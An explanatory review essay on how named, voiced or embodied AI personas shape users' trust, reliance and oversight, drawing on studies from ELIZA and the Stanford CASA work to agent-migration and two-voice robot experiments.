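# How human-like AI interfaces, and belief in an AI's persona, affect trust and oversight

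## What do persona, trust and oversight mean here?

People who converse with an AI system in ordinary language often treat it as a person. They greet it, thank it, confide in it and sometimes take its word as they would a colleague's. Companies encourage this when they give a system a name, a voice and a consistent manner. Psychologists were already studying social responses to computers in the 1990s, and engineers have spent decades studying when operators in cockpits and control rooms should rely on automation and when they should step in. Conversational AI raises both issues, because people who see a system as a person may trust it too much or too little, and may check, correct or restrain it differently.

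In an invented but ordinary exchange, a woman asks an AI assistant called Robin whether she can still get a refund on a train ticket, and reads that she has until Friday. On Thursday the railway refuses the refund because the deadline was Tuesday. She goes back to the chat and types, "You told me Friday. I trusted you." The reply is, "I'm so sorry. I should have been more careful." She writes back that it's fine, these things happen.

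### The model, the persona, the product and the company

Her "you" could mean the model, the persona, the product or the company. The model is the trained program that computes the words. In today's assistants it is a large language model, which learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. The persona is Robin, the character she talks to, including its friendliness and apologies. The product is what she opened on her phone, which combines a model with a name, written instructions, and perhaps a memory of past chats and a tool for looking things up. The company runs the product, decides what to promise about it and collects the revenue.

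The right fix depends on what failed. A model that confuses one railway's rules with another's needs retraining or replacing. A product with no access to current rules needs a link to them. A company that advertised dependable travel advice may owe the woman the price of her ticket. Making Robin sound more apologetic would not make the next answer about refunds more accurate.

The distinction between the persona and the model follows from how developers build these systems. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on the research blog of the AI company Anthropic, describes two phases of training. In pre-training, the model learns to continue documents of every kind, and doing that well requires simulating the people and fictional characters in them. In post-training, developers work on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and adjust the model until the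 Assistant's replies suit them. On this account, the model is something like an author, and the user is mostly talking with one of its characters. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to discuss the character's beliefs and goals, as one would for anyone in a story, but riskier to discuss the model's. They have found this mental model useful but are unsure how complete it is, and in particular whether the model has some agency of its own outside the character.

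There is some physical evidence for the split. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the default Assistant character to a single direction in a language model's internal activity. It finds that prompts written for the purpose can push the model away from the Assistant end of that direction, and that the model can also drift away during certain natural conversations. So a user can talk to the same model on two different days and meet a noticeably different character. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that the user is talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. If he is right, the woman who opens a new chat to complain may be talking to a different Robin than before.

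Sundar and Nass (2000) provide some evidence about which of the four users have in mind. In *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, they tested whether people who behave socially towards a computer are really thinking of an unseen programmer. Everyone in their first study had the same interaction with a computer, but the experimenters told some participants that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with the people who wrote its software. The two groups responded differently, and a second study, which replaced the programmer with another imagined person, also found a difference. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer as a source in its own right, because if they had been picturing a programmer all along, being told so should have changed little. The computers of 2000 had nothing like Robin's manner, so the result bears on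 whether users have the machine or its maker in mind, but not on whether they have the persona or the model in mind.

Opinion surveys show the same gap between machine and maker. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which polls people around the world about AI, ran three survey rounds in 2025 with roughly a thousand people in each. It asked whether they trusted AI chatbots to act in their best interests, and whether they trusted AI companies to do what is right. *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that they trusted the chatbots but not the companies. The difference in wording between the two questions may explain part of the gap. People who trust a chatbot but not its maker aren't necessarily confused, since many people trust their own doctor and distrust the hospital's owners. The comparison is limited, though, because a doctor can defy the owners, whereas the company decides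 how its chatbot behaves.

### Seeing a person and believing in one

Anthropomorphism means attributing human traits, such as feelings, intentions or a personality, to something that is not human. *On seeing human* (2007) sets out a psychological theory of when people do this. In that theory, the tendency depends on how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind, how much people want to explain what the thing is doing, and how much they want company. Anthropomorphism is therefore something an observer does, while a human-like cue is a feature of the interface that invites it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, list names, voices, faces, conversational turn-taking, emotional language and first-person self-reference as cues.

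Some researchers call deliberately building in such cues "anthropomimesis", to distinguish what the designer does from how the user responds. According to *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), anthropomimesis should usually lead users to anthropomorphise the machine, but not always. People also anthropomorphise machines with hardly any human features, and heavy human styling on an obviously non-human machine can seem fake and make people less likely to anthropomorphise it. Experimenters who add a name and a face therefore still need to check whether users saw the machine as a person.

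People also vary in what they attribute to an AI. Psychologists separate agency (planning, self-control, communication) from experience (pain, pleasure, hunger), and Freire and colleagues point out that someone can consider a system competent without thinking that it feels. The woman with the ticket may have thought Robin was a capable travel clerk without thinking that her complaint could hurt Robin.

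She may not have believed in a clerk at all, since people can respond socially to something they know is a machine. *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (Clark and Fischer, 2022) describes a drinks-serving scene with an English-speaking robot and three Danish adults. When the robot said "Cheers!", one woman answered "Cheers", lifted her glass and laughed, although the robot had no arms and could not drink. Then she tilted her head towards a companion and spoke to him in Danish, which would have been very rude in front of a person. Clark and Fischer explain the quick switch by comparing the robot to a hand puppet. People see the machinery, recognise that it depicts a character, and play along with the character while it suits them. They also remain aware of the designers, makers and owners who are responsible for the robot. Other researchers object that people absorbed in an interaction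 treat robots as actual social agents, with or without pretence.

Playing along may not always be voluntary. Freire and colleagues warn that users may respond to a computational system as though it had a human-like mind even when they know what it is, a pattern that goes back to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. A user can then correctly say what Robin is when asked, and still treat Robin leniently.

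Surveys rarely distinguish between these states. In CIP's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, 36.3% of respondents had felt that an AI truly understood their emotions or seemed conscious. That question combines two different impressions, and people can feel either one for a moment without believing it. One in five would rely on an AI's emotional support even knowing that it isn't "genuine", so their reliance wouldn't depend on that belief. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which covers people who use AI for social and emotional purposes, 31% considered their chatbot a friend, and another 15% said the relationship was "more complicated" than friend or not. Answers like the latter make it hard to sort users neatly into believers and unbelievers.

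### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

The standard terms come from research on automation. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. For AI, trust is a user's attitude that a system will serve them well when they cannot fully check it. Reliance is what the user then does, such as accepting the system's advice or acting on its answer.

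Lee and See place trust and reliance in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and other factors can intervene between the steps. An operator may trust automation but not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves. People also rely on systems they doubt. The woman might have strongly doubted Robin but not checked the railway's website because she was boarding a bus. A questionnaire would then have recorded low trust even though a log of her actions showed full reliance.

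Over-reliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned, while operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Which error is more common depends on the setting. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with two AI systems available. The teams failed to take correct advice in 3.9% of the cases where it could have helped them, and they abandoned a correct answer because of wrong advice in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with one. The second rate rose above 10% when both AI systems agreed on the same wrong answer.

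Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the system's reliability. Lee and See add two concepts. "Resolution" is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in a system's quality barely changes people's trust in it. "Functional specificity" is whether trust attaches to particular functions or to the whole system. A well-informed user might trust Robin to summarise an email but not to quote a refund deadline. It seems plausible that a persona makes trust less specific, because every function, good or bad, comes with the same name and manner, but this conjecture needs testing.

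Calibrated trust doesn't guarantee good decisions, so many researchers base their standard on what people do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI tools for lawyers, measures reliance by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output.

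Published studies do not all keep to these distinctions. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users go along with an AI's predictions. A reported finding about "trust" may therefore be based only on how often users accepted the AI's output. Definitions of over-reliance also differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a user starts with the right answer and changes it after wrong advice. By that definition, the woman with the ticket did not over-rely, because she had no initial answer to change. The broader definition, accepting wrong output, includes her case and better fits ordinary use, since most people ask an assistant about things they don't already know.

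### Three levels of oversight

Oversight means that people check, correct and stop an AI system and those who run it, and hold them to account. It happens at three levels, with different people in charge of each.

At the first level, a user checks an answer, for example by opening the railway's own page before she plans around Friday. At the second, someone responsible for the system corrects or stops it. A manager at the travel firm, for example, notices a run of wrong deadlines and switches off refund advice until the engineers have fixed the problem. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had a similar role, as did the pilots in another case from Lee and See, who trusted their autopilot and did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. At the third level, the public, the courts or a regulator hold the maker to account. They deal with the company, whatever the persona is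 like, and can demand records, award compensation or forbid a practice.

Trust affects oversight because, as Lee and See put it, it takes the place of supervision where direct observation is impractical. This is often sensible, since nobody can verify everything. It goes wrong when people trust a system because of its pleasant manner and stop supervising it.

The levels also depend on one another. A manager needs users who report errors, and a regulator needs complaints that name a company. The woman discovered the mistake, though late, and then told Robin that it was fine. Unless somebody reads the chat log, nobody else will learn what she found.

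### How the same rise in trust can help or harm

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company offers one AI system behind two interfaces, a plain one and one with a warm, named persona. Users of the plain interface accept 75% of the AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. The persona makes people more trusting, so its users accept 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Users who reject an answer work the question out another way and get it right half the time.

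Suppose the AI answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Users of the plain interface accept 60 of the 80 right answers (75%) and 8 of the 20 wrong ones (40%). They reject the other 32 answers and get half of those questions right, so their score is 60 + 16 = 76. Users of the persona interface accept 76 right answers and 16 wrong ones. They reject the other 8 and get 4 of those questions right, so their score is 76 + 4 = 80, and the persona has helped in this example.

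Now let the AI be right only half the time, and leave the users' habits alone.

| AI accuracy | Interface | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Answers rejected | Right after rejecting | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Plain | 60 | 8 | 32 | 16 | 76% |
| 80% | Persona | 76 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 80% |
| 50% | Plain | 37.5 | 20 | 42.5 | 21.25 | 58.75% |
| 50% | Persona | 47.5 | 40 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 53.75% |

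With the weaker AI the persona costs its users five points. A short formula shows where the effect turns. Write *p* for the AI's accuracy, *a* for the share of right answers that users accept and *b* for the share of wrong ones. Final accuracy is then

½ + ½ [*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*].

Moving from the plain interface to the persona raises *a* by 0.20 and *b* by 0.40. The change helps if 0.20*p* is greater than 0.40(1 − *p*), that is, if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, and harms if the AI is right less often than that. The persona has the same effect on its users in both cases, and only the system's reliability differs.

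The users in the example are probably less discerning than real people. They accept as much from the bad system as from the good one, so their trust has no resolution with respect to overall quality. Real people might notice that the AI is wrong half the time and grow wary. The example also assumes that the persona raises acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones, which only experiments can establish.

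Even the good result at 80% may not reflect good judgement, since someone who accepted every answer without reading it would also score exactly 80%. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* warns that people can do well by complying with an accurate system without exercising any judgement. The plain interface's users were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They accepted right answers 35 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 15 points for the persona's users. If a third design led people to accept 95% of right answers and only 40% of wrong ones, they would outscore both groups with either AI, scoring 84% with the better one and 63.75% with the weaker one.

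People using the persona also failed to challenge 16 of the better AI's errors, compared with 8 for people using the plain interface. A manager who looked only at final accuracy would approve the persona and would hear about fewer of the system's mistakes.

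## How does a user come to see an AI system as one particular person?

The worked example assumed that a warm, named persona changes how people respond. Before that can happen, users have to see the system as a person, and then as the same person each time they return. Researchers have studied the first step since the 1960s. They have studied the second less, and much of the evidence on it comes from experiments that move an artificial character between screens, phones and robots.

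### ELIZA's users

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's remarks into questions. ELIZA searched for patterns of words, changed "my" to "your" and filled in a template. When a user typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, it replied, "Your boyfriend made you come here?" ELIZA had no information about boyfriends or unhappiness beyond the words in its script.

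People still confided in the program. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He concluded that brief contact with a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He thought users unconsciously assumed that anything that asked about their troubles must be interested in them.

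These are anecdotes from one alarmed inventor, and others have interpreted the users' behaviour differently. The sociologist Sherry Turkle noticed that some people tried to trick ELIZA into talking nonsense, but many more avoided questions that would confuse it, which she thought they did to keep the illusion going. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, a professor of computational media, has argued that long sessions with ELIZA usually turn into this kind of play. If so, the users resemble the woman who said "Cheers" to Clark and Fischer's armless robot. Weizenbaum's daughter Miriam also objected to his story about the secretary. She thought the secretary had used the program because she needed somewhere to put her feelings and it was there, and that her father had mistaken this need for stupidity.

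### Habit, knowledge and need

In the 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University began testing such reactions in the laboratory. Their research is known by the title of a 1994 paper, *Computers are Social Actors*. They found that people follow social rules with computers, such as returning favours, while agreeing that computers aren't human and shouldn't be treated as if they were. Nass and Youngme Moon explained this using the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on mindlessness. A familiar situation triggers a familiar script, and people following a script overlook details that don't fit it. On this account, a computer triggers the script for dealing with people when it uses words, responds to its user and does a job people used to do.

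In Moon's *Intimate Exchanges* (2000), a computer interviewed each participant, offering information about itself and asking questions that gradually became more intimate. After a puzzle on paper, half the participants returned to the same computer and half moved to a different one. Both groups looked at 20 products and said whether they would buy them. Those who returned to the same computer found it more attractive and were more willing to buy. They seem to have felt goodwill toward the computer that had interviewed them, as a customer might toward a friendly salesman. But they may simply have been more at ease with a machine they had already used, and comparing these two groups can't rule that out.

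In 2010, Eun-Ju Lee used a computer that flattered people to test whether they respond socially to computers without thinking. Participants liked it better than a computer that made generic comments, but they were also more suspicious of its claims and dismissed its answers more often. When she gave them a second task to do at the same time, these negative reactions disappeared. Doubting the computer seems to have taken more attention than liking it. Someone who consults an assistant while cooking is similarly distracted, and may also be less likely to doubt it.

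In *On seeing human*, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo begin with the observer rather than the machine. Their first factor is knowledge. People know more about people than about almost anything else, so they draw on that knowledge first to explain how something unfamiliar behaves. They then correct their first guess with what they know about the thing itself, if they know anything about it and can spare the effort. The second factor is the need to predict. Someone using an erratic machine can make usable predictions by thinking "it doesn't like being rushed". The third is the need for company, which lonely people may partly satisfy by treating a pet or a gadget as a companion.

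The two accounts lead to different expectations. Suppose two people use Robin and see the same cues on the screen. One lives with several other people and has written software for years. The other lives alone and has never thought about how chatbots work. The three-factor theory predicts that the second user will see Robin as more of a person. It also predicts that Robin will seem more like a person when it behaves oddly, and less like one as users learn how it works. The Stanford account gives no reason to expect any of these differences, because in that account the same script runs whenever the cues appear.

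The two accounts also explain different things. Nass and his colleagues mostly recorded behaviour, such as whether people returned a favour. Epley and his co-authors asked when people believe that something has feelings and intentions. A user who thanks Robin out of habit fits the first account, and one who lies awake wondering whether she hurt Robin's feelings fits the second. Each account could be right about different people, or about the same person at different moments.

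Later evidence counts against the idea that the response is automatic. When researchers repeated experiments from the 1990s about thirty years later, participants no longer responded socially to desktop computers. The three-factor theory can explain this, because people now know a great deal about desktop computers. Another explanation, which Andrew Gambino, Jesse Fox and Rabindra Ratan proposed in 2020, is that people have developed separate scripts for machines and no longer need to borrow the ones they use with each other. Neither explanation implies that people would fail to respond socially to Robin, since a fluent chatbot offers far more human-like cues than a desktop computer.

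### From someone to someone in particular

Participants in Moon's experiment could tell which computer was "the same one" because it was a box on a desk. Users can't identify Robin this way, because the phone that displays Robin also displays other apps, and the model runs on servers they never see. Seoyeon Hong and S. Shyam Sundar found in 2011 that people working with cloud services judged the system by the online provider and less by the machine in front of them. So a chatbot's identity has to come from something other than the hardware.

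Designers can use four obvious cues to make an AI system seem like one particular person. A name gives users a way to refer to the system. The word "I" implies a single speaker, even when a search tool supplied half the answer. A steady manner and a memory of earlier conversations help users recognise the system, as they help people recognise an old friend on the phone. ELIZA had a name and said "I", and people confided in it even though it could not recall last week's conversation. Users can therefore see a system as a person without all four cues, though they might need all four to see it as the same person in a later conversation.

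Sophie Körner and colleagues at Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz examined how readers judge a chatbot's personality from its writing, in a study published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026. According to Nautilus' *We Attribute Personalities to Chatbots, Even When We Know Better* (2026), they gave 70 people and seven chatbots standard questionnaires on self-esteem, narcissism and the "big five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The people and chatbots also wrote short descriptions of themselves in German. Ten human readers and six chatbots then rated each text's writer on these traits and guessed whether the writer was a person or a machine.

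The chatbots described themselves as more agreeable, more conscientious and less neurotic than the people did. Their big five scores were also consistent from one day to the next, with a correlation of 0.88 (1 would be perfect agreement), according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic newspaper report *هل يمتلك الذكاء الاصطناعي شخصية؟* ("Does artificial intelligence have a personality?"). Psychologists usually get similar figures from people. The human readers rated the chatbots more favourably than the human writers on all five traits, and Deutschlandfunk Nova's German radio item *Chatbots halten sich für besonders stabil* puts the largest gap at emotional stability.

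The readers correctly identified 71% of the machine-written texts and 95% of the human ones. Eight of the ten readers mentioned length as a giveaway, and when the researchers compared texts of more similar length, overall accuracy fell from 83% to 74%. Körner and colleagues conclude, in Nautilus's account, that people tend to treat chatbots as though they had personalities even when they know that a machine wrote the text. The experiment supports a weaker claim, because the researchers asked for trait ratings of every text, and a reader can judge how agreeable a passage sounds without believing that an agreeable person wrote it.

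The readers also may not have perceived seven different characters. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that the chatbots differed more clearly in their questionnaire answers than in the ratings of their free writing. Readers may have picked up a calm, conscientious temperament common to chatbots more easily than the traits that distinguish one from another. Even their impressions of human writers were rough, with an average correlation of 0.28 between the readers' ratings and the writers' self-reports. A user who is sure she would know Robin anywhere might be recognising traits that many chatbots share. The sample was small, though, and included old models such as ChatGPT 3.5 and Orca 2, so newer chatbots may be easier to tell apart.

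A chatbot's self-description can also shift with the language of the conversation. Digital Trends' *New study finds chatbots exhibit different personality traits across languages* describes an experiment at the University of Science and Technology of China in which five chatbots answered a 60-statement questionnaire 30 times in each language. Their answers were generally stable within a language but differed slightly between languages. ChatGPT-4o's score for open-mindedness, for example, was 4.74 out of 5 in English and 4.81 in Mandarin. A bilingual user would probably not notice such a small difference in conversation.

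Psychologists disagree about whether language models have personalities. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) compared models' questionnaire answers with six defining characteristics of human personality and found that the answers fully met none of them. Models' descriptions of themselves also may not match how they behave. In another study, human and AI judges largely agreed with one another about 2,500 samples of models' behaviour, but their judgements differed from the models' self-descriptions. This matters less to users than to psychologists, because users never see the questionnaires. They respond to the manner of the replies, and possibly to what they have been told about the system. In an experiment by Jucks (2025), people thought a chatbot warmer and more benevolent when its description emphasised kindness. Describing it in human-like rather than technical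 language made no significant difference.

### Taking an agent from one body to another

In an ordinary chat, users encounter an AI system's name, manner and memory together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributes to their seeing it as one particular person. Researchers can separate these effects by moving a character from one device to another and choosing which features it keeps. They call this migration or re-embodiment. An embodiment is the physical or virtual body through which an AI system acts or speaks.

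*Do i remember you?* (Aylett, Kriegel and colleagues, 2013) used a treasure hunt to test the effect of a virtual character's memory. The character started on a screen and then moved to a mobile phone to accompany the player in the search for clues. The researchers varied whether its memory of the interaction moved with it, with 15 players in each of three conditions. Players rated the character as more competent when it remembered, but memory made no significant difference to whether they had a strong sense of one consistent identity. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The result still goes against the intuitive view that being remembered makes an agent feel like the same one.

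A later experiment, *Migratable AI* (Tejwani, Moreno and colleagues, 2020), varied what an agent knows separately from how it looks and sounds. Its 72 participants went through a mock visit for a job interview. Each began "at home" with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, which went over the day's schedule and asked how they felt about the interview. A mobile robot then met them at the front desk and led them to a waiting area, where they interacted with a smart TV. For half the participants, the robot and the TV took on the home agent's round, panda-like face and its voice, while for the other half each device had its own look and voice. Independently of this, the robot and the TV already had half the participants' names, reasons for coming and feelings about the interview, while the rest had to repeat this information. Each of the four combinations had 18 participants and the same number of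 conversational turns.

Participants filled in questionnaires on trust, competence, likeability and social presence, which is the feeling of being with another social being. They also played a game for money with each agent. Each side had four tokens, and each token was worth $1 if the player kept it or $2 to the partner if the player gave it away. A participant's score was the number of tokens they gave plus the number they expected to get, divided by the maximum of eight. The table shows average scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and an asterisk marks a score that is statistically significantly higher than the one in the column to its right.

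| Measure | Information carried over | Information not carried over | Look and voice carried over | Look and voice not carried over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, questionnaire | 0.668* | 0.611 | 0.666* | 0.613 |
| Trust, token game | 0.497* | 0.329 | 0.459 | 0.369 |
| Competence | 0.721* | 0.647 | 0.719* | 0.649 |
| Likeability | 0.777* | 0.710 | 0.770 | 0.717 |
| Social presence | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.613* | 0.530 |

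A familiar face and voice increased the sense of company, but carrying information over did not. In the game, carrying information over raised the score from about 2.6 to about four tokens out of eight, while the smaller gain from a familiar face and voice could have been chance. People's sense that someone is with them and their willingness to risk money on that someone may therefore have different causes.

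The effect of each kind of continuity depended on the other, which these averages don't show. On both measures of trust, people who got the same look and voice along with the shared information scored significantly higher than each of the other three groups, and Tejwani and colleagues report no significant differences among those three. Some of the participants' comments suggest why. When an unfamiliar agent knew what a participant had told another one, it could seem as if the devices had been gossiping. One participant wrote "I no longer trusted Alexa" after the receptionist turned out to know what they had told Alexa. In the opposite case, where the agent looked and sounded the same but had none of the shared information, another participant wrote that "it didn't feel that my agent was there".

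That last comment is about identity, but the questionnaires had no question about whether the speaker, the robot and the TV were one agent or three. They covered trust, competence, likeability and social presence. The experiment therefore shows how a continuous look and voice affect people's opinion of a set of devices, but only the comments indicate whether people thought they had met the same agent each time. The researchers also changed the look and the voice together, so the results don't show which one produced the effect.

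People don't seem to find it strange for an agent to change bodies. In *Re-embodiment and co-embodiment*, Luria, Reig and colleagues (2019) had participants act out scenes with mock-ups of future agents. Some agents stayed in one body, some moved from body to body, and some moved into a body that another agent already occupied. Participants were comfortable with agents that moved, and felt that these made the service more seamless and efficient. But they had concerns about agents doing this in situations that called for expertise or concentration. This may be because people expect a specialist to be a particular person with a job and a place to do it, and an agent that was just doing a different job elsewhere doesn't fit that expectation.

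In a follow-up study, *Not Some Random Agent*, the same group (Reig, Luria and colleagues, 2020) brought 24 pairs of people to a mock clinic, department store and hotel. In some scenes, each person's own "life agent" took over the service robot to deal with its user. At the clinic, one of these agents broke off to mention that a parcel had arrived at the person's home. The robot was a cardboard body with a tablet for a head, so the researchers gave every agent its own name, voice and profile picture to show which one was controlling the robot at any moment. They chose these cues for the design and did not compare them with one another.

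### Two agents in one robot

Since a familiar voice can suggest that three devices share one agent, a robot with two voices might seem to contain two agents. *Meet My Sidekick!* (Moore, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a wheeled robot that has a camera on top and a telescoping arm with a gripper. Twelve participants met a single agent called Ping. Another twelve met Ping and Pong, who shared control of the whole robot, spoke from its head and called themselves "we". For the last twelve, Ping controlled the head and wheels and Pong controlled the arm. Each said "I", and Pong spoke from a small speaker on the wrist. Pong's voice was Ping's at a slightly higher pitch, and in both two-agent versions Pong did the talking about handling objects.

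The robot then made a series of staged mistakes. While sorting blocks alongside the participant, it twice failed to pick one up and later dropped another off the side of the table. In a second task, the participant and the robot were laying out blocks in a row together when the robot swept them all onto the floor.

Participants were asked afterwards where each agent was located. Nine of the twelve people in the split version placed Ping in the head and Pong in the gripper. Seven of the twelve in the shared version did the same, although both voices had come from the same place. Many people apparently concluded that Pong was in the gripper because Pong talked about picking things up. But four participants seem to have mixed up the two names, and others asked for a reminder of which voice was which.

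The number of agents also changed whom people blamed. All twelve participants who had met Ping alone blamed Ping. After the sorting task, eight of the twelve in the split version blamed Pong, while eight of the twelve in the shared version blamed both agents. The second task produced a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant. Moore and colleagues suggest the pattern was weaker because sweeping the blocks away involved both turning the base and moving the gripper, so it looked like a joint mistake.

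Participants' ratings were less clear. Moore and colleagues had expected Pong to lose trust in the split version while Ping kept it, but the planned analysis did not support this. In an exploratory analysis, they swapped the answers of the four people who had apparently confused the names. With the answers swapped, Pong's reliability score fell from 4.53 to 3.10 out of 7 over the session, while Ping's did not fall significantly. They rightly treat this as preliminary because they decided whose answers to swap after seeing the data.

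They also suggest that a designer could assign the jobs a robot is likely to botch to a small, separate persona, so that its failures don't damage trust in the rest of the robot. This could be fair if the arm really is worse than the head and users learn to watch the arm. But in the study, one team wrote every line for both agents and planned every failure. The questionnaire let participants blame Ping, Pong, both or neither, but not the people who built the robot. If a company used the same design in a product, customers could direct their complaints at the minor persona instead of the company.

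### Which cues make it the same one?

The best evidence comes from the few studies that asked people directly which agents they thought were present. *Meet My Sidekick!* shows that two names, a slight difference in pitch and a division of labour are enough to make most people perceive two agents in one robot. In an earlier experiment by Alexandra Bejarano and colleagues, which Moore and colleagues describe, three robots spoke at the same time in a shared voice and called themselves "we", and participants thought that a single identity controlled all of them. Voice and wording can therefore increase or reduce the number of agents that people perceive. But both experiments combined several cues, so neither shows the effect of a name or a pronoun alone.

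The work an agent appears to do may matter as much as its name. In the shared version of the Ping and Pong experiment, participants had no separate speaker to guide them, but most still located Pong by the work it talked about. Familiarity also helps. Reig and colleagues summarise a long-running study of a mock smart home in which people found it easier to recognise an agent as it moved between devices once they were used to how it moved.

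There is less evidence than often assumed that memory makes an AI seem like the same individual. The treasure hunt tested this directly and found no significant effect, although *Migratable AI* reports, in its review of earlier research, that memory helps people see one consistent agent. In both experiments, memory made agents seem more competent, and in *Migratable AI* it also made people more trusting with money. A company that adds memory to make Robin feel like the same Robin may mostly be making Robin seem more capable. Memory could matter more over months of conversation than it did in a treasure hunt or a 45-minute visit, particularly for people who use a chatbot as a companion.

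A name, the word "I" or a steady manner may lead users to see a text chatbot as one particular person, but this is still largely an assumption. It is reasonable because people identify each other by such things, and the training that Marks and colleagues describe is meant to produce a consistent Assistant character. Körner and colleagues found that readers can form an impression of a chatbot's temperament. Recognising the same chatbot again is a different task, and it may be hard, since the readers' ratings differed only weakly between chatbots. Companies routinely put a new model behind an old name, but none of these experiments tested whether users would notice the change.

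## What changes when the AI speaks aloud, through a speaker, a robot or a drone?

When Robin's reply about the ticket appears on a screen, the reader has to imagine how Robin sounds. If the phone reads the reply aloud, the company has chosen a voice, and listeners tend to hear a sex, an age and sometimes an ethnicity in it, even when a computer produced it. The same reply can also come from a loudspeaker on a shelf, a robot at a reception desk or a drone overhead, and listeners may treat any of these objects as the one talking. Speaking the reply aloud doesn't make it more accurate, so any extra trust listeners place in it comes from the delivery.

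### Hearing an answer as well as reading it

In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Michelle Cohn and colleagues tested the effect of adding a voice to the same written answers. In the study, 2,165 American adults aged 18 to 90 used a mock chatbot with prepared answers. Each person clicked "Ask" on twenty set questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard a synthetic female voice speak them. The researchers also varied whether the answers opened with "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

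People who heard the voice saw the system as more human-like and rated its answers as more accurate. But they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were about as likely as people who did not hear it to say they would check its answers against other sources. What they said may not predict whether they would actually check, because the question was hypothetical and saying "yes" took no effort.

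The word "I" mattered less than the voice. It did not make the system seem more human-like, and its effect on the other ratings depended on the topic. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, but had the opposite effect on answers about careers. The researchers speculate that "I" sounded like an expert on medication but like someone giving an opinion on careers. They also suspect that people stopped noticing the opening phrase because it was the same in all twenty answers, whereas the voice continued to the end of each one.

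Participants who saw the system as more human-like also tended to rate it as more trustworthy. This is a correlation, and because each participant gave both ratings, someone who enjoyed using the system might have scored it highly on both. In the experimental comparison, which is stronger evidence, the voice raised anthropomorphism ratings but not overall trustworthiness ratings.

Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, found no sign that speech affected the generations differently. They compared four generations of Americans, 1,530 people in all, using the same variations in speech and wording. Generation Z, then aged 18 to 26, did see the system as less human-like than the older groups did, trusted it less and rated its answers as less accurate. Baby boomers were more likely to say they would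 check information about medication and health disorders, and Generation Z information about cooking.

Other experiments recorded what listeners did. Schreuter ran a general-knowledge quiz in which an assistant tried to influence people's final answers through text, a robotic voice or a human-like voice. People went along with the human-like voice significantly more often than with text. This shows that they relied on it more, but not whether they were wrong to, because good advice can change people's answers as well as bad advice. *Believing Anthropomorphism* describes an earlier experiment in which people invested money with a computer system. They invested more when it had a standard southern English accent than when it had a Liverpool or Birmingham one, but only if it was giving them good returns.

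### Five voices and five opinions

A company can easily give one system several voices. Lee and Nass (2004), in *The Multiple Source Effect and Synthesized Speech*, tested how this affects persuasion. Forty students visited a bookshop website and listened to five favourable reviews of each of three little-known novels. Half the students heard one synthetic voice read all five reviews, and the other half heard a different synthetic voice for each review. All the voices were male and obviously artificial.

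Lee and Nass then repeated the experiment with forty other students, who first read a short explanation of speech synthesis, typed a sentence into a demonstration website and heard it in different artificial voices. The table gives average scores on scales from 1 to 10.

| Measure | One voice | Five voices | One voice, after the demonstration | Five voices, after the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
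| Social presence of the reviewers | 2.83 | 4.26 | 2.69 | 4.27 |
| Own opinion of the books | 4.51 | 5.63 | 4.66 | 5.64 |
| Expected opinion of other readers | 4.99 | 5.93 | 5.30 | 6.08 |
| Credibility of the website | 4.29 | 5.19 | 4.98 | 4.71 |

The first three differences were statistically significant in both experiments. The difference in credibility fell just short of significance in the first experiment and disappeared in the second. Learning how the voices worked barely changed their persuasive effect, so ignorance of the technology doesn't seem to explain that effect.

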